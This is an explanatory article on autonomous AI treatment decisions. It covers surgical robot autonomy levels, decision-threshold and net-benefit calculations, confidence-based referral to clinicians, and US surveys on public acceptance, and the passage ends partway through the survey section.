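# Autonomous medical decisions by AI: public acceptance, clinical risk thresholds and the surgeon's role

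## What it means for a machine to make a treatment decision

An autonomous medical decision is a treatment choice that an AI system makes and that takes effect without a clinician approving it in that particular case. Hospitals mostly use AI for decision support instead, in which software reads a scan or estimates a risk, and a doctor and a patient then decide what to do. The difference matters most where a wrong choice can kill or disable. Surgery is the clearest example, since an operation injures every patient, including those it doesn't help.

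Choosing which patients should have surgery is a different task from operating on them. It requires software but not a robot, although people usually picture a surgical robot when they hear of machines making surgical decisions. Progress in one task is weak evidence of progress in the other.

### Three decisions behind one operation

Suppose a 58-year-old woman's brain scan shows a probable glioblastoma, a fast-growing cancer that few patients survive for long. Her doctors can take a biopsy, a small tissue sample for diagnosis, and treat the tumour with drugs and radiation. Or they can perform a resection, opening the skull to remove as much of the tumour as they safely can. Williams, Layard Horsfall and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brain Tumour Surgery*, report that more extensive removal is associated with longer survival, but that about 10% of glioblastoma resections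 leave the patient with neurological impairment, such as a weak arm or lost speech.

If she has the resection, someone has to choose the route through the skull and decide how much tissue to remove. During the operation, someone has to judge, millimetre by millimetre, where the tumour ends and the brain begins.

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), which reports on the iRobotSurgeon public survey, distinguishes three kinds of choice. The management decision is whether the patient needs surgery for the disease. Operative planning covers the type of surgery and how to approach it. Technical execution covers choices during the operation, such as where and what to cut.

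AI already assists surgeons to some extent with all three. For the management decision, Williams and colleagues describe a neural network that outperformed traditional methods at predicting one-year survival in patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. Another system estimates from scans whether a surgeon could remove a glioblastoma. For planning, algorithms trace the tumour and the structures around it. For execution, one team imaged the exposed brains of six patients with a camera that records many wavelengths of light, then used a neural network to label the tissue. The network identified the background correctly 98% of the time, but the tumour only 42%.

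### Facts and preferences

A decision is preference-sensitive when a patient has more than one reasonable treatment and the right choice depends on what she values. The woman with the glioblastoma faces such a decision. If she works as an interpreter and dreads losing her speech more than dying some months sooner, the biopsy may suit her better. Another patient with an identical scan might accept that risk for a chance of living to meet a grandchild, and knowing more about the tumour would not make either choice wrong.

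Uncertainty about the facts is a separate problem, though clinicians face both at once. Williams and colleagues say that no high-quality evidence guides the choice between biopsy and resection, and they cite a study in which two neurosurgeons were more likely to disagree than to agree on whether a glioblastoma was resectable. A good algorithm might reduce such disagreement, but someone would still have to specify how this patient weighs preserving her speech against living longer. If the algorithm's builders set it to maximise survival, they have already made that choice for her.

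### Support, override and autonomy

Suppose a hospital gives an AI system a role in deciding a patient's treatment. As decision support, the system displays her predicted survival and risk of impairment, perhaps with a recommendation, and nothing happens until she and her surgeon choose. In a machine decision with override, the system puts her on the operating list and the surgeon can remove her. In an autonomous decision, the system puts her on the list and the operation goes ahead without any clinician approving her case. Her consent is a further safeguard under all three arrangements, because she can refuse the operation.

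Guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, describes a medical system's autonomy through four functions. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises them, they are generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. In decision support, the machine generates options and a person selects one. If the machine selects, it has made the decision, even if a surgeon then does all the cutting. When a person can override the machine, the machine still selects, but the person monitors it and can step in.

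When a surgeon can override an AI system, the system's autonomy depends a good deal on the default. If the surgeon must sign each entry before it takes effect, a clinician approves every case and the system works much like decision support. If entries stand unless someone objects, the system makes an autonomous decision in any case that nobody opens, even if the hospital's policy calls it something else.

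Even researchers who want more automation tend to keep the approval step. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, discuss robots that would steer a catheter through the blood vessels to remove the clot causing a stroke. More than 690,000 people a year in the United States have this kind of stroke, and rural patients often lose valuable time travelling to a hospital that can remove the clot, which is a strong case for having a capable machine on site. In their proposed design, the software suggests a plan for each subtask, a clinician reviews and approves it, and the robot carries it out under close supervision, with a specialist watching remotely if needed.

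### The scale from level 0 to level 5

Engineers usually grade surgical robots on a six-step scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. The names and boundaries of the levels vary slightly between papers. For levels 1 to 5, the outline below draws on *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) and a January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

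- Level 0, no autonomy: the surgeon performs every part of the operation.
- Level 1, robot assistance: a robot extends the surgeon's hands, and the surgeon controls every movement.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task. An example is AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out while the surgeon supervises. TSolution One does this when it mills bone for knee and hip surgery.
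- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot operates with no human involvement.

Sources sometimes place the same kind of machine at different levels. The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, copies the movements that a surgeon makes at a console. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts it at level 0 for that reason, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 1. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put it at level 4 and stress that the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the bone once the surgeon has validated the plan. These sources agree on what the machines do but use different scales, so a level number means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from.

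The scale also leaves something out. It grades how much of the planning and cutting a robot does, and a level 3 robot plans a knee replacement for a patient whom a surgeon has already chosen. The invented cases in the iRobotSurgeon survey make the gap visible. This is how the survey's designers assigned the three decisions in four of their five cases:

| Case | Whether to operate | Which operation and approach | What to cut |
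|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery through a remote-controlled robot | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Spinal screws that a robot inserts to a surgeon's directions | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot |
| Hip replacement by a robot, on a surgeon's recommendation | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| Pancreatic cancer surgery with a technique the robot devised | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The last row is doubtful. The designers attribute the management decision to the robot, but in the text that respondents read, a surgeon refers the patient for the procedure and so makes at least part of that decision. In none of the five cases does a machine decide whether to operate and a surgeon do everything after that. This arrangement is possible, since a hospital could give the whole management decision to software and still run a level 0 operating theatre.

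### Robots that carry out operations

Lee and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records up to December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots cleared for sale. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. One of the level 3 robots mills bone, another takes prostate biopsies and the third harvests hair follicles. Lee and colleagues note that the robots at levels 2 and 3 all depend on a surgeon to review the automated action or plan and decide whether to use it. Their count is nearly three years old, but Yang and colleagues still wrote in July 2026 that no one had achieved full autonomy.

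Laboratory robots have gone further. The best known come from Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University, whose Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) performed keyhole surgery on the intestine of a live pig in 2022. According to Observador's *Estudo. Robô realiza a primeira cirurgia realista sem ajuda humana* (2025), the team had marked the tissue beforehand, and the robot followed a strict preset plan in a tightly controlled setting. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* lists two obstacles to using STAR on people: it lacked a failsafe for detecting its own errors and redoing the work, and it was slower than a human surgeon.

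The group then trained a robot on three basic tasks: handling a needle, lifting tissue and suturing. Each took a few seconds, Observador reports. A later robot, SRT-H, took on a much longer sequence without STAR's preset plan. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested it on cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder, in *SRT-H* (July 2025). The system's upper layer produces two instructions in ordinary language, one for the task at hand and one for correcting a mistake (for example "move the left gripper closer to me"), along with a flag that determines which applies. The lower layer turns the chosen instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to its project page, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and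 then showed it how to recover.

Recovery matters because small failure rates compound. If each of the 17 tasks in the sequence succeeded 99% of the time, independently and with no way to recover, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time. In one of the team's videos, the tool that applies clips moves toward two tubes at once, and the upper layer redirects it to one.

Kim and colleagues then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention, though it took longer than a surgeon would.

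The result is impressive but narrower than the news coverage suggested. Reports described a robot removing a gallbladder, but according to the project page, the work covers only the clipping and cutting portions of the operation. *ImitateCholec*, a paper on a dataset of more than 18,000 such demonstrations, divides that one phase into 17 tasks. Eight trials are also few. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still succeed in eight in a row about 5% of the time. GDN Online reported that the organs had already been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot coped when the team used red dye to simulate blood.

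*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026) describes a robot that learned to remove an appendix by training on 849 demonstrations in live animals. It completed the operation in three of four live rabbits under shared autonomy, in which a human kept part of the control. The researchers also tried training the system first on tissue outside the body, but this changed none of its decisions in the live animals. Four rabbits and one system are limited evidence, but if the finding holds more widely, a robot's success on bench tissue is a poor guide to how it will perform in a patient.

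Some recent surgical robots look more autonomous than they are. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (July 2026) reported that humanoid robots standing at the bedside performed gallbladder operations on two live pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the robots from a console throughout.

Whether machines already treat people autonomously depends on what counts as autonomy. Gumbs and colleagues point out that machines following a programmed sequence routinely treat patients: lasers reshape the cornea, robots mill bone, and radiosurgery systems deliver a planned dose to a target in the brain. Systems that learn from demonstrations, such as SRT-H, are not in routine use. The January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* notes a lack of clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

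### Machines that choose the operation

STAR, SRT-H and the rabbit robot all started work after a person had decided to operate, so none of them had to assess whether the animal would be better off without surgery.

The nearest thing to a machine that makes life-or-death treatment decisions alone is a much older device, the implantable defibrillator, which monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Gumbs and colleagues call such devices "level 5 in all but name" because they sense, decide and act for years without a clinician's involvement. Each shock is a fully autonomous decision, but an unusually easy one to delegate, because the patient may die within minutes, nobody has time to consult, and she and her doctor agreed to the device beforehand. The glioblastoma decision is harder to delegate because the woman has days to think and two reasonable options.

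None of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues classified, and none of the autonomous devices that Gumbs and colleagues list, decides alone that a person will have major surgery. Such a system may still exist, because Lee and colleagues searched for electromechanical devices, which would exclude a program that only selected patients for surgery. Among systems already in use, a score that ranks patients for liver transplants is closest in its stakes, and a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions comes closest to operating without a clinician.

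## How a risk threshold for such a decision is worked out

A system that puts patients on an operating list without asking a clinician can estimate the probability that each patient needs surgery, but it also needs a cut-off above which patients go to theatre instead of home. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to calculate this cut-off. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) notes that doctors seldom do the calculation at the bedside. Unlike a program, a doctor can get by with a rough sense of when surgery is worth the risk.

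### The treatment threshold

Suppose some patients in a group with the same symptoms have a disease that surgery would cure. Let p be the probability that a particular patient has it. Her case can end in four ways, each with a utility, which is a number for how good or bad that outcome is.

| | She needs surgery | She does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | U1 | U2 |
| Do not operate | U3 | U4 |

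The expected utility of a choice is the average of its possible endings, weighted by their probabilities:

Operate: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Do not operate: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Surgery is the better choice when the first total is larger. Write B for U1 − U3, the benefit of operating on someone who needs it, and H for U4 − U2, the harm of operating on someone who doesn't. The condition becomes p × B > (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

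p > H / (H + B)

B is what a patient who needs the operation gains from it, minus the harm from the anaesthetic and the wound, which she also goes through.

If H is 5 and B is 20, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%. Only the ratio matters, so values of 1 and 4 would give the same answer. The ratio can also be calculated from a threshold, which is useful because few people can put a utility on a lost year of life. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His answer implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

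A second patient weighs the harm of surgery twice as heavily, so her H is 10. Her B is still 20, which makes her threshold 10/30, or 33%. If both patients have a 25% probability of needing the operation, the expected gain from surgery is 1.25 units for the first (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 5) and −2.5 units for the second (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10). The same scan and the same correct probability lead to opposite decisions, which were determined by whoever chose H and B.

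### When the diagnosis is already certain

The formula applies to a patient who may or may not have the disease. In many surgical decisions, however, the diagnosis is clear and the uncertainty is about what will happen next, such as whether an unruptured aneurysm (a weak bulge in a brain artery) seen on a scan will burst. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the original formula gives the wrong result in such cases if the same event serves as both the "disease" and the harm that treatment prevents, because the calculation then counts it twice.

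They solve this by treating the diagnosis as certain and asking how high the risk of the event must be without treatment to justify treatment. If a complication of treatment is as bad as the event itself, the threshold is the risk of the complication divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. For the aneurysm, suppose an operation carries a 4% risk of stroke or death and prevents 80% of ruptures. It is then worthwhile when the risk of rupture without treatment exceeds 5%.

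Djulbegovic and colleagues used rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, as a real example. In a trial of patients who had already had one clot, 7.1% of those on placebo had another, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. The double-counting calculation gives a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends, while the corrected one gives 5.9%. A programmer who picked the wrong version would build software that withheld the drug from almost everyone it could help, even if the software's predictions were accurate.

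The threshold is 5.9% if patients consider a clot and a major bleed equally bad. Some patients consider a clot 22 times worse, and for them the threshold falls to 0.3%. With the same medical evidence, patients' values can therefore change the threshold about twentyfold.

### Who chooses the numbers

In ordinary practice, doctors and patients do this weighing in conversation. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a younger man with school-age children who has a low threshold for a biopsy because he wants any lethal cancer found early, and an older man whose threshold is high because his doctor doubts that early detection would help him. Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand more than a 20% risk of aggressive prostate cancer before accepting a biopsy. That limit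 is also a value judgement, though many urologists might share it.

The builders of an autonomous system must either set the weighing in advance or have the system ask each patient for it. If they fix one threshold for everybody, the two patients at 25% get the same treatment, which is wrong for one of them. If they train the system to imitate past decisions, it learns whatever balance the surgeons in the records struck. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that a system from an outside supplier may have a very different risk tolerance from the organisation using it, and that the difference is hard to detect or correct. Their warning is about autonomous AI in general, but it would apply to a hospital that buys a surgical selection program.

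*Clinical AI needs visible value labels* proposes a label that would report how a system behaves on test cases where values matter. It might show that a model's choices match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. The label would help a hospital choose between products, but the system would still have to ask the second patient to arrive at her 33% threshold. Her answer could depend on the wording of the question, and some patients have no settled view, so the system would still need a default.

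### Calibration

Comparing p with a threshold makes sense only if p is right. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states that, of 100 people with a predicted risk of x%, close to x should have the disease. A model that meets this requirement is well calibrated.

Researchers more often emphasize a model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients who have the disease above those who don't, than its calibration. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. A model can rank patients perfectly and still give them the wrong risks. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy. A urologist might notice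 that the figures were too low, but an autonomous system with a 20% threshold would select nobody, since no prediction could exceed 10%.

Smaller errors change the decision only when a patient's risk is near the threshold. If her true risk is 25% and her threshold is 20%, a model estimate of 18% is only seven points too low, but it means she doesn't get the operation. A model can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group, if it overestimates women's risks and underestimates men's by similar amounts.

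A well-calibrated model may still not be useful. If a fifth of patients need surgery, a program that assigns every patient a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a surgeon choose whom to operate on. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) therefore treats clinical utility as a further test after discrimination and calibration.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is a measure of that utility. It counts the patients a model rightly selects and subtracts those it wrongly selects, after converting the second group into units of the first:

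Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of selected patients who need surgery, FP (false positives) is the number who don't, n is the total number of patients and t is the threshold. The ratio of H to B is t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 20%, this is 0.25, so four unnecessary operations cancel out one necessary one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 need surgery. At the 20% threshold, a model selects 350 patients, of whom 150 need surgery and 200 do not. Its net benefit is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.25, which is 0.10. Vickers and colleagues explain that this makes the model as beneficial as a method that selected only 100 of the 1,000 patients, all of whom needed surgery.

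| Strategy | Necessary operations | Unnecessary operations | Accuracy | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on nobody | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Operate on everybody | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0 |
| Follow the model | 150 | 200 | 75% | 0.10 |
| Perfect selection | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0.20 |

A model has to beat both operating on everybody and operating on nobody to be worth using. Operating on everybody scores zero here because the share of patients who need surgery happens to equal the threshold. With a lower threshold, it would score above zero, and the model would have to beat that higher score.

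The accuracy column shows why a plain percentage is a poor safety standard. Refusing surgery to all 1,000 patients is 80% accurate but helps none of them, while the model benefits patients despite being less accurate. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports a speech by Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI and works with US states on rules for medical AI. He asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knew. The percentages alone can't answer the question because they leave out how common the condition is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

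Because net benefit is an average, it doesn't show which patients are affected by errors. In the example, 50 patients who need surgery don't get it, and net benefit would be 0.10 whether they were a random mix or all had the same unusual form of the disease. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue more generally that a system of acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors fall on high-risk cases.

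### When the machine should pass the case on

An autonomous system can send a case to a surgeon instead of deciding for itself whether to operate. Pauker and Kassirer added a similar option to their own model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where a doctor faced with a middling probability of disease orders a further test before deciding whether to treat. Like a further test, sending the case to a surgeon has drawbacks but may prevent a mistake.

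The following derivation, which is an illustration and not an established clinical formula, shows when referring a decision to the surgeon is worthwhile. Let m be the probability that the machine's decision about this patient is wrong, and s the probability that the surgeon's would be. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and c the burden of referral, including the surgeon's time and the patient's wait.

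Expected loss if the machine acts: m × L

Expected loss if it refers: c + s × L

The machine should act when the first is smaller, which means when

m < s + c/L

The term c/L is the amount by which the machine's error probability may exceed the surgeon's. Suppose the surgeon would be wrong 5% of the time and a referral counts as a loss of 1 unit. If a mistake counts as a loss of 20 units, c/L is five percentage points, and the machine may act with an error probability of up to 10%. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1,000 units, c/L falls to 0.1 percentage points. A machine that errs more often than the surgeon can therefore be worth using for decisions that are easy to correct, because it saves time. When a mistake can kill, the time saved counts for almost nothing, and the machine has to be about as accurate as the surgeon.

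The machine also has to match the surgeon on each kind of case. For example, a surgeon might err on 5% of patients of every kind, while a machine errs on 1% of 900 ordinary patients and 21% of 100 unusual ones. Over all 1,000 patients, the machine would make 30 mistakes and the surgeon 50, so a hospital that compared averages would hand every decision to the machine. If the machine decided only the ordinary cases and referred the rest to the surgeon, the total would fall to 14.

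The assumptions behind this rule are hard to meet in surgery. The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, although an unnecessary operation and a missed one do different kinds of harm. It requires someone to know m and s for the individual patient, and it requires the surgeon to judge independently of the machine's suggestion. It also assumes that a right answer exists, which is doubtful for a preference-sensitive decision such as the choice between biopsy and resection in glioblastoma. Finally, it leaves out a patient's wish to have a person decide.

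The burden of referral, c, may also vary. In emergencies such as those that implantable defibrillators treat, waiting for a clinician can kill the patient, so c rises along with L and the allowance doesn't fall to zero.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A referral rule works only if the machine's confidence drops when it meets an unusual patient. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (June 2026) proposed making this a condition of letting AI systems prescribe drugs without a clinician's approval. The system must attach a calibrated confidence to each decision, and it must stop and hand the case to a clinician whenever that confidence falls below a set level. They note that neural networks are often miscalibrated and that large language models in particular tend to be overconfident, which would lead a system to proceed with cases it should refer.

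LaRocco and colleagues also want the system to report why it is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model was trained on too few patients like this one. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the case itself is ambiguous, so that several treatments are defensible and more training data would not show which is best. For an ambiguous case, they would have the system show the clinician the competing options. For a case unlike those in its training data, they would have it show the patient's data without a recommendation, because any suggestion would be unfounded and a busy clinician might follow it anyway.

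When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, referring the case to an experienced surgeon can prevent mistakes, because the surgeon may be much less likely to err. When the case itself is ambiguous, the surgeon may be no better at predicting the outcome, but can ask the patient which risk they would rather take.

The two categories are harder to separate than their names suggest. LaRocco and colleagues count a case as ambiguous if the medical literature does not clearly favour one treatment, yet a good trial might settle the question next year. The glioblastoma choice is partly of this kind because high-quality evidence is lacking, but it also depends on how the patient feels about losing her speech, which is not a gap in human knowledge. Using a model to estimate its own uncertainty is also circular, because its confidence estimates are least reliable for the patients it has the least information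 about.

LaRocco and colleagues tested the proposal by surveying 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Asked how much such a mechanism would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without one. Those clinicians would not necessarily permit it with one. Support for prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was 5% or lower for every kind of new prescription, and reached only 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients.

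Respondents rated safety on a five-point scale where 3 meant "about the same" as a system with no escalation. They gave a calibrated system 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06, so they apparently considered unreliable escalation less safe than none. The survey's wording may have influenced these ratings. It asked people to compare agents labelled "Calibrated" and "Uncalibrated", and defined calibrated escalation as halting when confidence falls below a threshold, without explaining what made the confidence calibrated.

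The answers about ignorance and ambiguity were more informative, because respondents read descriptions of the two situations without the technical names. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options and 15.3% wanted the system to withhold any recommendation. When the training data contained few similar patients, 46.9% wanted no recommendation and 36.9% still wanted a summary of the options. Clinicians' preferences therefore varied with the source of the uncertainty, but fewer than half supported withholding the recommendation, which is what LaRocco and colleagues advise.

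Respondents did not agree on who should set the confidence threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies with mixed membership together received 59.5% of answers, and AI companies received 5.3%. In scenarios where a patient had a serious drug reaction, respondents held organisations more responsible than individuals. They also held the clinician more responsible for agreeing with the system when its confidence was low than when it was high.

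These are the views of 136 prescribers, mostly from a single university-associated hospital system, and only 17 were surgeons. The argument for a gate applies to surgery more readily than the percentages do. If anything, it is stronger there, because a resection is permanent, whereas a doctor can often stop a wrong prescription.

LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge two objections. The first is that medicine already uses treatments that nobody fully understands, so it may be unfair to demand an explanation of the machine's confidence in every decision. The second is that separating the two kinds of uncertainty may prove unreliable with real patients, in which case limiting the system's scope and designing it cautiously might protect them better. They reply that the separation needn't be perfect, but that a system with authority to act must have some auditable signal for when to stop.

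They also say that their conditions remove much of what "autonomy" usually means, leaving something closer to supervised decision support. How far this is true depends on how often the machine refers a patient to a clinician. In the example of 1,000 patients above, it refers 100, and the other 900 still receive a decision that no clinician has approved.

### Which surgeon the machine has to match

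The referral rule compares the machine with "the surgeon", and a regulator would have to specify which surgeon. In a hypothetical group of patients, a machine chooses wrongly 8% of the time, the average surgeon 10% and the best surgeon 4%, while patients who see no surgeon get the wrong treatment 30% of the time. The machine fails if the standard is the best surgeon, but it passes if the standard is the average surgeon, and passes easily if the alternative is seeing no surgeon.

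The argument for using the average surgeon as the benchmark is that patients would otherwise see a surgeon of roughly that skill. If a hospital rejects the machine because it is worse than the best surgeons, two more patients in every hundred get the wrong decision than if it had used the machine. But surgeons vary, and a patient whose own surgeon errs 5% of the time would be worse off with the machine. Different surgeons also tend to make different mistakes, while a flaw in one program recurs in every hospital that installs it.

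That last worry supports the stricter comparison with the best surgeon. A developer can copy a program at almost no cost, so raising it to the highest standard improves care everywhere it is used. A patient facing an irreversible operation can also sometimes seek a second opinion at a specialist centre, which makes the best surgeon a real alternative for her. But most patients can't, and holding a program to a standard that nearly all human surgeons would fail may leave patients exposed to those surgeons' errors. The best surgeon is also hard to identify, because among many surgeons with small caseloads, the one with the lowest error rate has probably been lucky as well as skilled.

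Comparing the machine with having no surgeon makes sense where help would otherwise come too late or not at all, as with Yang and colleagues' rural stroke patients. For them, a machine much worse than a good specialist might still save lives. But the shortage could become permanent, because a health service that accepts a weaker machine in poor districts that lack surgeons has less reason to send surgeons there.

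This argument is better suited to performing an operation than to choosing one. A surgeon in another city can't operate, but she can review a scan and talk to the patient by video, so patients with no surgeon nearby can often still have one make the management decision. If no one nearby can operate, a patient the machine selects for surgery still has to travel. For planned surgery, the realistic comparison is therefore usually with a remote specialist. Asking surgeons what error rate they would tolerate in a machine won't settle the standard unless they say which human they are comparing it with.

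### What 250 safe cases prove

Whatever the comparator, someone has to show that the machine meets it, and a short safety record is weak evidence that it does. Suppose a system has decided 250 cases, the number in a rule Utah adopted for its prescription pilot, without serious harm to any patient. If the true rate of serious harm is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)²⁵⁰, which is about 5% when r is 1.2%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out rates much above 1.2% but is compatible with any lower rate.

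The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The same reasoning limited what SRT-H's eight successful gallbladder trials could prove.

If a system has handled 250 cases without a serious harm, the upper limit on its rate of serious harm is 1.2%, which would mean 120 serious harms in 10,000 patients. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a serious harm, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. One serious harm among the 250 cases would raise the limit to roughly 1.9%. The record also could not show that the system was safer than people, because a surgeon whose decisions seriously harmed 1% of patients would still have about an 8% chance of handling 250 cases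 without a serious harm.

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate could be close to zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that when drug regulators use the same rule, a side effect that nobody has observed can look more common than it is.

Vickers and colleagues would object to putting so much weight on confidence limits. In classical decision theory, a person choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This reasoning is sound when she must choose now and a mistake would only delay her by five minutes. But a hospital considering an autonomous system can usually keep using its surgeons while it collects more cases, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

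The count of adverse events also depends on what investigators looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators searched, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a system selects patients for surgery, the search has to include the patients it turned away. A death from bleeding during surgery appears in the hospital's figures that day, but a patient whose tumour grows after she is refused an operation may die two years later in another town.

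Zabolotnii and colleagues, most of whom work for a health technology company, propose giving clinical AI authority in stages. It would first flag problems, then make recommendations that people review, and act directly only within narrow limits once the evidence is convincing. This is sensible, but if clinicians checked all 250 decisions and corrected the bad ones, the absence of harm would reflect both the AI's performance and the clinicians' corrections. To learn how the AI would perform alone, they would have to record every proposal it made, including those they stopped.

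## What population surveys say about acceptance

About half of Americans say in surveys that they would accept AI making medical decisions if a doctor could overrule it. Fewer than one in ten would accept it with no doctor involved. Most of these surveys are about medical care in general. The few on surgery are about surgical robots, and none covers whether AI should decide that a patient needs an operation.

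### Comfort with and without a doctor

The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America released the largest recent survey in November 2026. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of the 5,330 US adults surveyed were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. The margin of error was 1.7 percentage points.

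Gallup also asked about two particular jobs under different arrangements:

| | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides with AI's help | AI decides, no doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Choosing medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

Comfort drops by about 40 points when no doctor is involved, which is the result the headlines reported. More surprisingly, people were about equally comfortable with the scenarios in the first two columns, although one describes a machine making the decision and the other describes decision support. Perhaps they don't mind who decides first, provided a doctor makes the final decision. Or they may have taken both descriptions to mean that a doctor and a computer would handle the case together. If so, the 56% is weak evidence of how people feel about machine decisions in particular.

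The middle column also shows that about half the respondents weren't comfortable even with a doctor who uses AI for help. If the same people also reject AI working alone, they make up more than half of those who weren't comfortable with AI reviewing images by itself (48 of 87 percentage points). They object to AI in their care, so a better safeguard against a machine acting alone might not change their minds.

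The word "override" is ambiguous. Thompson describes a doctor who can "change or override" the AI's decision, and Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes one who can "review and override" it. Neither wording makes clear whether the doctor must approve each decision or whether decisions stand unless the doctor steps in. If they stand by default, the AI alone decides every case the doctor doesn't open. Some respondents who told Gallup they were comfortable may have been picturing a doctor who checks every decision.

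Gallup also surveyed 1,007 clinicians, and 36% of them thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson compares this with the 56% and reports a 20-point gap, but one figure can't be subtracted from the other, because the 56% is a share of patients and the 36% is a share of clinicians. If exactly 56% of every clinician's patients were comfortable and every clinician knew it, 100% of the clinicians would say that most of their patients were comfortable. The clinicians probably do underestimate their patients' comfort, since with a national figure above half, more than 36% of them should have mostly comfortable patients. The size of the error is unknown, though, and their patients may be sicker and more cautious than adults in general. In the past year, 89% of the clinicians had used AI for work, so unfamiliarity with the technology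 doesn't explain the low estimate.

### Two answers from the same people

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, found even less support for AI acting alone. Respondents came from a standing panel whose members Pew selects at random (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*). For each of eight tasks, they could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it.

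For making a diagnosis, 3% of respondents chose AI on its own, 47% chose AI with a final review, and 41% were not open to it. For analysing scans, 6% chose AI on its own. More did so for clerical work, with 29% choosing it for scheduling an appointment and 17% for ordering prescription refills.

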